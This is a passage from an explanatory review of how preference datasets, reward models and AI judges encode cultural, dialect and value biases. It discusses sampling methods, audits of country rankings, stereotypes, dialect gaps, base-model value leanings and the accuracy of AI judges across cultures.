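For example, when GPT-4o replied four separate times to the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", every reply began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another said that life is not all about productivity.

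With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. If a model wrote each answer independently, annotators would have to read at least 23 per prompt for 60% of sets to contain a traditional answer.

To find out whether better coverage improves learning, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and paired them with three different collections of answers:

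1. answers that Llama 3.3 wrote independently
2. PRISM's original answers, from 21 models
3. answers that Llama 3.3 wrote together, using negatively correlated sampling

GPT-4o then played an annotator with a single fixed preference, such as always choosing the most traditional answer. Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on its choices by four methods, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers fitted the preference better than the original model's. A score of 50% means that the training achieved nothing. These are the results for the larger model with direct preference optimisation:

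| Preference to learn | One model, independent answers | PRISM's original answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

PRISM's answers came from 21 models, but they were hardly more useful than answers from a single model. Negatively correlated answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four values, four methods and two models. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples. GPT-4o's preference was perfectly consistent, so human carelessness cannot explain the poor results in the first two columns. When the answers to a prompt tied, the researchers picked one at random, so the training data for those prompts was almost all noise.

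Zhang and colleagues say that standard methods "fail" on PRISM's answers, which is slightly too strong, because the smaller model reached 65% on survival values with reinforcement learning. Length may also have held PRISM back, though it is not the main problem. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up project, the original models were told to stay under 50 words, which leaves little room to express any values. But Llama's independent answers had no such limit and did no better.

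These results suggest another reason why the small models trained on British, American, Chilean and Mexican ratings from PRISM ended up so alike. Even if the four groups of raters had different values, they may have had few chances to show it with the answers they were given to rate.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first message of each conversation, annotators saw three answers written together and one default answer. Meta told them to follow their own opinion and not to consider what the company might value.

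The dataset has two features that PRISM lacks. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement over identical options. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which could reveal a wish that none of the four answers met. However, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that annotators marked only their favourite, so their ranking of the other three is unknown. PRISM's ratings do record such rankings.

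The annotators are less representative than the people in the survey. They all had to know some English, because the instructions were in English. In each country, between 7% and 17% of annotators had no education beyond secondary school, and in India 69% were men. Meta provides a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They studied only five countries and relied on GPT-4o's verdicts. On answers to PRISM's prompts, these matched their own 86% of the time on the traditional axis and 78% on the survival axis. They also tested only two axes of value. They think two are enough to show that ordinary sampling is inadequate, since it misses even these well-known differences. They consider the test weaker evidence for their own method, because they have not shown that it helps with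 other kinds of preference.

The diversity of the answers also depends on the model that wrote them. Llama generated every answer in Community Alignment, so the traditional answers reflect how Llama represents tradition. An annotator in Kerala may find all four answers unfamiliar and pick the least odd one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. Negatively correlated sampling expands the range of preferences that can be measured, but only within the range of human disagreement that the model represents.

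### Differences within and between countries

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences differed little between countries such as India and France, but a great deal between people within each country. The Inglehart–Welzel axes did not separate the five countries, even though the axes come from surveys in which countries differ widely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because their prompts were everyday and unpolitical, such as choosing a wedding toast or a present for a niece. The original surveys ask about God, abortion and national pride.

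Some of the variation within countries is noise. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned the two axes, or roughly seven per axis. Without the default answers, a typical American's score on an axis is based on about three choices. If every American had picked at random among the remaining answers, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.25 around the balanced point, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Movva and colleagues predicted choices in Community Alignment better when they gave each annotator separate weights, which would not have helped if annotators had no stable tastes of their own.

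The narrow range of answers is a better explanation for the similarity between countries than noise, since chance errors in the national averages are tiny with 3,000 people per country. An American company's model wrote all the answers in English, and the researchers dropped some prompts that seemed unsuited to other cultures. The survey could therefore have missed national differences in the same way that PRISM's answers missed differences in values.

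The share of people choosing the default answer, 61% in the United States and 35% in India, suggests that the countries did differ in something. Noise alone could explain the gap only if nearly three quarters of the Indian choices were random. Llama's usual style may appeal more to Americans, or it may translate poorly. Neither effect would show up on the two value axes.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a simple program to guess which of five countries a person came from, using all their answers to a large survey of values. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings because many small differences add up. Suppose two countries differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 40 unrelated questions. Country then explains about 2% of the variation in any one answer. A single answer identifies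 a person's country 56% of the time, while all 40 together identify it 83% of the time. A system that can guess a user's country from their opinions may therefore still be poor at predicting which answer they would like to a particular question.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment, once for India and once for Brazil. They compared its answers to workplace and social dilemmas with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older survey of managers' cultural values. Its answers moved moderately closer to India's scores but no closer to Brazil's. Training on synthetic examples built from people's survey answers worked better for both countries. This fits the view that choices among everyday answers contain only a weak national signal, though a decades-old survey of managers is an imperfect standard for either country.

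A European study found a larger role for country. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, took the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries to questions about values and opinions and put the same questions to ten recent models. They then scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal traits, including income, education, religion and age, explained together. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, and the gaps between countries hardly shrank when the researchers adjusted for these traits.

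For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about basic personal values, such as the importance of being rich or of helping others, than on the full set of questions. The full set included current issues such as climate change and equal pay, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that it may partly capture each country's political climate and media.

Wightman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured different things, so neither study refutes the other. Wightman and colleagues measured whether people agree with a model, but someone may hold traditional views without wanting a chatbot to repeat them. Their score also combines dozens of questions into one number, so two people can have the same score while disagreeing with the model about different things.

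Both studies nevertheless suggest that country is worth recording but is a poor substitute for information about the individual. Even with country and all 15 traits, Wightman and colleagues could explain at most 43% of the variation in how well people matched a model. How much country matters also seems to depend on the subject, so a developer might reasonably consult national samples about same-sex adoption but ignore nationality when a user asks for a headline.

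The most harmful way to use country would be to train a system until its answers match a national average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical population of two equal groups, where 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A. A developer who checked only the national figure would approve the model, and most people in both groups would get the answer they did not want.

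## Whose values trained reward models favour

A trained reward model gives a score to any answer, so researchers can examine it directly by changing one detail, such as the country someone comes from, and seeing how the score changes.

Audits of this kind look for three different faults, and people often call all of them bias. Using Morocco as an example, they are:

- **Dislike of a group.** "I am from Morocco" scores lower than "I am from Canada".
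- **Disagreement with its opinions.** An answer that most Moroccans would endorse scores lower than one they would reject.
- **Misjudgement of its culture.** An answer that gets Moroccan table manners wrong scores higher than one that gets them right.

A reward model can, for no obvious reason, score one country above another as an answer to "Where are you from?" It can also prefer a wrong account of Moroccan table manners, or favour the majority's view where Moroccans disagree. A model can have one of these faults without the others, and they need different remedies. Moroccans can say which account of their table manners is right, but where they disagree, a score that suits the majority will go against the minority.

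### A ranking of countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found an apparent bias against some countries in Starling, an openly available reward model. They had it score the answer "I am from {country}" to the question "Where are you from?", changing only the country. English-speaking Western countries scored higher than countries in the Middle East and Africa.

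Those scores come from a single question, and they might reflect how often each country's name appears in text. The results of a larger test are harder to explain this way. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as which country has the best flag and which country you would never want to visit. For each question, they put 181 countries into a template answer and ranked them by score, reversing the ranking when naming a country was a criticism. They then averaged each country's ranks across the questions.

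The reversal removes some of the effect of familiar names. Suppose a country's score is

score = s · a + f

where a measures how favourably the model treats the country, s is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and f is a bonus for a familiar name. Reversing the critical questions turns −a + f into a − f, so f cancels out if there are equal numbers of both kinds of question. If 70% of the questions were positive, 40% of f would remain.

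The United States ranked above every other country except Morocco. Western Sahara, which borders Morocco, was among the lowest, so the ranking does not simply place Western countries above the rest. A country's rank also varied a lot from question to question. The United Kingdom came first among the 19 countries that Ryan and colleagues compared with opinion polls, but its average rank was only 68, where 91 would mean no preference.

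Starling's ranking correlated at 0.93 with American opinion of the same countries in Gallup's 2017 poll and at 0.85 in its 2023 poll, each of which surveyed about 1,000 US adults. People in many other countries might also put Canada near the top and North Korea at the bottom, so polls from elsewhere would be needed to tell whether the ranking is distinctively American. The feedback that trained Starling came from GPT-4, so American annotators cannot have supplied the ranking directly. Part of it may come from the base model, which *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) identifies as a source of such leanings.

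The ranking also had little effect on the language model that developers trained with Starling. That model still ranked countries much as other models with the same base did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these did not come up in training, so the reward model could not influence the answers. A fault in a reward model therefore indicates that the chatbot may share it, but confirming this requires testing the chatbot.

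### Stereotypes that cancel out

A reward model could also treat a group badly by giving higher scores to stereotypes about it. StereoSet, a common test, gives a short context about a person and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used it to test seven reward models, mostly in 2024, and found no common pattern. Some chose the stereotype most often, while others chose all three about equally.

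*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), a newer audit of 27 models, found more of a pattern. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured their opposites. One widely used reward model, Skywork-8B, looked neutral overall because its leanings on race and gender nearly cancelled out. It scored the opposite of the stereotype higher in 57% of race pairs and 36% of gender pairs, and in 49% of pairs overall.

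The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. Another model, InternLM2-7B, chose the opposite of the stereotype 59% of the time, but only 45% of the time when the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text. An audit that used only one prompt could have found a leaning either toward or against the stereotypes. All the sentences are in English, so the test provides little evidence about stereotypes that circulate in other languages.

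Choosing a reward model for its general quality is not a reliable way to avoid stereotypes. Models with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but not gender stereotypes. Even for race and religion, the family of the base model predicted this better than the RewardBench score did.

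### Agreement with people's opinions

Elle measured disagreement with 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, which record how 60 demographic groups answered.

1. The reward model scores each possible answer to a question.
2. The Boltzmann rule, with β set to 1, turns the scores into percentages.
3. A distance measure compares these percentages with a group's actual answers. A result of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no match.

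Elle did the same with PRISM's participants, using a different distance measure. The overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 and depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with.

This kind of measure can favour a reward model that does not distinguish between answers. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% no. A model that scores both answers equally predicts an even split, which gives a match of 0.90. A model that scores yes higher by 5 predicts that 99% will say yes, and its match is only 0.61, although yes is the majority answer. Multiplying every score by ten can also greatly change the match, even though the order of the answers stays the same.

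The order in which groups matched was more stable across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. People from the American South with less formal education matched best, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views matched worse. But some agreement is unsurprising because three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant. The ranking could also be another effect of the measure, since a model with weak opinions will match a more divided group better.

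Elle then tried to steer the models towards particular groups. The prompt described a person from the group, told the model to answer as that person, or included a survey question and answer giving the person's background. All three methods had little effect on how well the models matched the group, and most models matched it better without them.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, looked at values instead of demographic groups. Only two of the six models they tested were trained reward models, and the other four were general language models acting as judges. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers to questions from PRISM that implied opposite replies to an item in the World Values Survey. For example, one answer might treat religion as central to life and the other might not.

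When the models had no information about the user, they tended to choose answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. Their choices on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people varied from model to model. On the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, their choices leaned strongly towards secular-rational values and moderately towards self-expression. The chatbot answers that Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured leaned in the same direction.

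This position depends on ten survey items and on answers written by one model, GPT-4o. If its secular answers were more convincing than its religious ones, a judge that scored only quality would look secular. Human reviewers accepted 98.6% of the samples they checked, so gross errors are unlikely, but a small difference in quality could remain.

Placing the models on a map of countries is also difficult. *GYROval* (2026), another benchmark of cultural values, does not do this because its model scores and countries' positions are in different units. The model scores are shares of responses, while the positions are factor scores, which combine standardised survey answers. Ghate and colleagues put models and survey respondents through the same procedure, which helps, but choosing between two finished answers is still not much like answering a survey. For instance, the models moderately favoured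 answers that expressed low satisfaction with life. This would be a sign of survival values in a person, but a reward model's choice can't be interpreted that way because it has no life of its own to assess.

We can therefore conclude that these models chose secular answers more often than traditional ones, but not that any of them is culturally closer to Sweden than to Italy.

Steering worked better here than in Elle's study. Without a description of the user, the models picked the answer that suited the user 42% of the time. The best model reached about 75% with a full profile of around 200 statements about values and four about style, and over 99% with only the relevant statements. The last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 got right with that information. Still, a statement of someone's values would plausibly help more than a demographic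 label, from which a model has to infer those values.

When one answer matched a user's values and another matched their preferred style, the models usually favoured the one that matched the style. For example, someone who wanted a short, warm answer that reflected traditional values would often have got one that was short and warm but didn't reflect those values.

Finished language models have shown similar leanings. Ryan and colleagues compared models with survey answers from seven countries, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Llama 2 began 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and ended 3.5 points closer to American opinion. All the models they tested moved towards American opinion relative to Chinese, Jordanian and Nigerian opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion. Reward models cannot explain all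 of these changes, because the training also included example answers to imitate, and two of the four assistants had used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

More recent systems are biased in different directions for different countries. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared advice from three leading chatbots with survey data from ten countries. The advice was generally too individualist, most of all for Nigeria, but too collectivist for Japan. The paper attributes the Japanese result to traditional stereotypes that no longer match Japanese survey responses.

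### Judging what is right in a culture

A reward model that matches people's opinions may still misjudge their customs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark called CARB to measure such cultural errors. It has 8,576 test sets covering ten cultures, each in its own language. In each set, the model must pick the one suitable answer out of four, so random picking would score 25%. Strong language models wrote the suitable answers using accurate notes on the culture, and models given the wrong notes wrote the unsuitable ones.

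| Model | English | German | Arabic | Vietnamese | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (general model as judge) | 71.5% | 83.4% | 69.9% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 75.9% | 78.1% | 67.6% | 69.9% | 73.0% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 77.5% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 64.3% | 71.0% |

The low scores for Arabic do not prove that the models understand Arab culture worst, because each culture has its own questions and the Arabic ones may be harder. Comparing models within one language avoids this problem. Qwen3 beat INF-ORM by 14 points in Vietnamese but trailed it by 6 in English, a reversal that harder questions alone could not produce. Part of the English result comes from questions about idioms, on which the general models did unusually badly.

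CARB covers common knowledge, values, safety and language, and values were the hardest. But the values questions use the World Values Survey to represent public opinion in each country, so they measure disagreement with that opinion at least as much as misjudgement. An answer that suits a dissenter in Vietnam may count as a mistake. GPT-4o translated these questions from English, and although three people edited the prompts, any remaining awkwardness could lower scores in some languages and not others.

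Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores depended on cultural content or surface cues. They took 100 answers from each of the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish sets and made several versions. In one they changed the cultural fact, which should change the score. In others they removed the culture's name, switched the language or rephrased the sentence, which should have little effect. The best models' scores changed mainly with the fact, while weaker models' scores changed more with the wording. A weak model might therefore give a high score to an answer that names China but gets the custom wrong.

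Unlike Starling's ranking of countries, CARB scores predicted the results of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. The reward models' CARB scores accounted for over 60% of the variation in the trained models' performance on cultural tests, while scores on a translated general benchmark accounted for less than 10%. GPT-4o graded two of the three cultural tests, so its own biases may explain some of the agreement. The training prompts were multilingual, which may explain why the reward models' cultural judgement carried over to the trained models when Starling's ranking of countries did not.

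### Dialect, or clumsy translation?

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. It examined whether the models misjudged text in this variety and whether they were biased against it.

One study tested whether reward models judge answers less accurately in African American Language, using software rules to rewrite the prompts and answers of 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the rewrite, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher.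 The test assumes that the better answer in one dialect is also the better answer in the other, which seems reasonable in the PIN example.

The evidence that reward models score African American Language lower is much less consistent. When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the two versions of each answer, all 17 models favoured mainstream English, most by a wide margin. When they used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets with a mainstream English version, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two favoured neither.

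Clumsy translation could explain the difference. In an earlier check of some of the rewriting rules, raters who spoke the dialect gave the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The models may have given lower scores to sentences that no speaker would write. On the other hand, Mire and colleagues scored the human-written texts without a prompt, and tweets are unlike the answers that reward models are trained on. Settling the matter would require natural answers to real prompts, written by speakers of the dialect.

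Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, found that training image generators with reward models made them sexualise women more and show less demographic variety. But *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) warns that simple audits of image scorers with synthetic images get both the direction and the size of a bias wrong. With photographs of real faces, it found only a weak bias that varied between scorers.

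Mire and colleagues also found that when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the same dialect. They see this as steering speakers towards mainstream English. But some speakers may prefer mainstream replies. The paper cites a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

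Newer reward models do not consistently penalise African American English. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight showed a reliable difference, but it was small and its direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning. When Elle scored single words without context, those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only in the standard ones, so the models evidently do not just penalise dialect words.

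Even the small score differences on whole problems may have no practical effect, because the dialect was in the question. A reward model could take two points off every answer to a question in African American English, and a language model trained on its scores would still learn to give the same answer, because only the gaps between the answers' scores matter. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test avoids this problem by checking whether the reward model ranks the answers in a different order.

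A dialect gap can also arise without a reward model. Ryan and colleagues gave language models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English, and asked them to name the secret word. Raw models did almost equally badly on all three groups, with gaps of about 1 percentage point. Finished assistants improved on all three, but most on American English, and the gap grew to as much as 17 points. Most of this gap appeared while the models were learning from example answers, before any training on preferences.

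Differences in writing style could also produce a gap between groups. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly recent reward models and found that length and expressions of doubt affected the scores of all five. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges favoured the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time.

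In a community where polite speakers soften what they say, the penalty for expressing doubt would lower the scores of polite answers. An auditor might mistake this for bias against the community itself and recommend hiring annotators from it. That could help, but there may be a more direct remedy. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activity that separates hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the penalty, and average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench stayed at 70.1%.

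## Same feedback, different base model

Developers start a reward model from an existing language model, the base model, which has already learned from far more text than any feedback dataset contains. Hiring different annotators would not remove a leaning that the reward model had before it was trained on feedback.

### Freedom and love

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such leanings in ten leading reward models. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 possible answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained reward models of both kinds on the same preference data, and its Llama model ranked "freedom" first while its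 Gemma model ranked "love" first.

Two models are too few to generalize from, and the evidence from the full set of ten was mixed. Models with the same base ranked words more alike, but so did models with similar positions on RewardBench. Once Christian and colleagues controlled for RewardBench position, sharing a base model explained little additional similarity.

Most of the same researchers returned to the question in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used a psychologists' dictionary of words for agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "family" and "friendship"). When the prompt asked for the best thing, the six Llama models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion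 words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random value from the higher one is larger than a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

The Llama models' ten top-scoring words included, on average, 3.7 communion (relationship) words and 2.3 agency (achievement) words. The Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

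When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. As with the critical questions about countries, this makes it unlikely that the models simply favoured familiar words, which reward models tend to score higher. But Llama models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those differences may therefore have little to do with values.

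### Reading a reward from two models' probabilities

To find out where the gap came from, the researchers compared the base models themselves, which produce probabilities instead of scores. The mathematics of RLHF connects the two. Suppose a language model gives answer y the probability p(y) before training. In theory, training it on a reward r gives the new probability

q(y) = p(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

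where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This looks like the Boltzmann rule with unequal starting weights, although β here controls how far training can move the model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = (1/β) · [log q(y) − log p(y)] + constant.

The implicit reward between two language models is the reward that would turn the first into the second. One can calculate it for any two models, even if nobody trained one from the other.

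Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and "Love" 60% of the time, while Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and "Love" 20%. With β at 1 and the constant at zero, the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, for "Freedom" and log(0.20/0.60), or about −1.1, for "Love".

The raw formula can give high scores to text that either model is very unlikely to produce. If a meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, its implicit reward is 6.9, more than twice that of "Freedom". The researchers therefore multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" then scores 0.63, "Love" scores −0.44 and the fragment scores almost zero. To test the weighted score, they trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and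 all ten ranked at the top.

They then compared a small Llama with a small Gemma on the original question. Of the 85,517 words and fragments the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Meta and Google had already trained these assistants on their own feedback, so the companies' annotators could have produced the gap. But the same difference appeared when the researchers ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their probabilities in the base versions of the two small models, which had only learned to predict text. At least part of the gap therefore dates from pretraining, though the comparison does not show which texts or design choices caused it.

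### How much feedback closes the gap

The ten public reward models differed in size, developer and training method, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the small Llama and the small Gemma, kept every setting the same, and used the Bradley–Terry formula. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

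On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing without closing. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. Offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion more than Gemma's did, and they still differed from both of the others even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team trained two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, on more than 630,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between them. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its leanings too.

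Training on the Skywork comparisons changed both models' values and brought them closer together. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision".

People supplied few of these judgements, so the results don't establish that pretraining outweighs human judgement. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the dataset's first version, which had 81,973 comparisons. People labelled 17% of them, GPT-4 labelled 10%, and ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama, labelled the remaining 73%. The training runs used a second version, which leaves out examples that overlap with RewardBench, according to *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Its proportions should be similar.

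Nearly half of the first version also concerned mathematics or code. Choosing between two solutions to an equation, like choosing among the four secular replies to a grieving user, does not show whether someone values freedom more than love, so the base model's existing leanings can survive. The runs therefore show that ordinary feedback leaves such leanings in place, but not how many comparisons it would take to change them if annotators were choosing between answers about family and independence.

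### What this means for annotators and culture

When two reward models learn from the same comparisons and still differ, the annotators can't be the reason. So an auditor who finds that a reward model leans towards secular answers should not assume that its annotators were secular. The annotators may still explain much of what the two models have in common.

Independent work supports this. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a model of polite human speech to language models during training. The models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

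Agency and communion resemble the individualist and communal values that psychologists contrast when they compare countries, and the disjoint and conjoint models of agency described earlier. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared no human populations, so it can't show that Llama is culturally American or Gemma culturally Indian. Both come from American companies, and Gemma leans towards communion, so Qwen's stronger leaning the same way needn't reflect Chinese culture.

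The words are also a poor guide to culture. In the 1995 survey, Indians were much more willing than Americans to marry without love, so a high score for "love" is weak evidence of a communal society. One-word answers leave out most of what separates cultures, such as who a person owes loyalty to and what they should give up for those people.

### When a language model gives the feedback

Developers increasingly have a language model do the annotator's job, so a language model's leanings can enter a reward model through the feedback as well as through the base model. One version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used for its Claude models. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a method in which people write a set of principles and a second AI ranks pairs of answers according to them. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) breaks Claude's published constitution into 329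 separately scored criteria and uses AI feedback to set their initial weights.

Written principles are easier to inspect and change than the tastes of 40 contractors, but the judging model still has to apply them. One of the 329 criteria concerns excessively harsh feedback, and the same comment may seem brutal in one office and honest in another. The model has to decide whether the comment is too harsh, and its assumptions about how people would react take the place of the human model. Those assumptions may include mistakes such as the exaggerated view of human rationality described earlier.

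*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the problem as

R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x)

where R* is the true reward of answer x and δ is the judge's consistent bias, such as a liking for long answers. Suppose two answers are equally good but δ is higher by 0.5 for one of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the judge picks that one 62% of the time, and more comparisons only make the reward model surer of the mistake. (Human annotators can share a bias too, so this is a difference of degree.)

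The formula assumes a single true reward. If people in one country prefer answer A by 1 and people in another prefer B by 1, a judge that scores the answers equally is wrong by 1 for both. Correcting it for the first country makes it wrong by 2 for the second.

### Whose judgement AI judges match

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma et al., 2026) measured this kind of error with 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half of them American and half Chinese. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered a question about each image on a five-point scale. Annotators mostly agreed within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). For example, Americans tend to associate convenience store food with low quality, while in China these stores sell fresh meals.

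Six recent AI judges, three American and three Chinese, gave scores closer to the Chinese annotators' than to the American annotators', with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points. Almost all of the difference came from the Chinese images, and the main cause was that the judges rarely gave low scores. When the American annotators rated an image 2 or below, the judges did so only 10–24% of the time, so their scores were closer to those of whichever group was more generous. Asking a judge to answer as an American helped only a little, and the developer's country mattered even less, with an effect of about 0.1 points. The study had ten annotators and chose many of its images because the groups disagreed, so it is better evidence of how the reluctance to give low scores affects agreement than of a general lean towards China.

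Averages can hide this sort of mismatch. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses safety ratings of chatbot conversations to check whether an AI judge could replace human annotators. Four models passed when compared with all the annotators together, but three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed when compared with Latinx annotators alone.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI in a short scenario was behaving badly, for instance by stereotyping someone. On four of the 11 underlying questions, most people said yes in some countries and no in others, so no judge could match every country's majority with one answer. The best of four judges agreed moderately with each country's majority, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But each majority came from only five people, and Claude had written local versions of the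 scenarios, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the scenarios rather than the countries.

AI judges can be much further off for communities they presumably have less information about. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), AI judges rated how well AI-generated stories fitted five African communities. For Xichangana, they gave scores in the 60s to stories that community representatives rated at 24.5 on average. The Xichangana representatives also agreed poorly with one another, so their average is an uncertain standard. The judges did best on Hausa, where the representatives agreed most.

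In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges and reward models the same content in 23 languages and found higher scores for languages with less text online, such as Hindi and Hebrew. This difference is an effect of language and is not evidence about values. As with the dialect scores, it does not necessarily distort training, because adding the same bonus to every answer in one language doesn't change which of those answers is preferred. It does cause harm when a developer applies one cutoff to every language. In a safety test, one reward model passed 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

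By contrast, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges favoured the major language when directly comparing answers in two different languages. Even when both answers were in the same language, judges were less accurate in African languages than in European ones, especially on cultural subjects. These errors do affect training, because they change which answer the judge prefers.

Using a different model as the judge may also change the result. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, two judges scored the same 840 answers for individualism, and their scores correlated at only 0.575, so each judge's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the other's.

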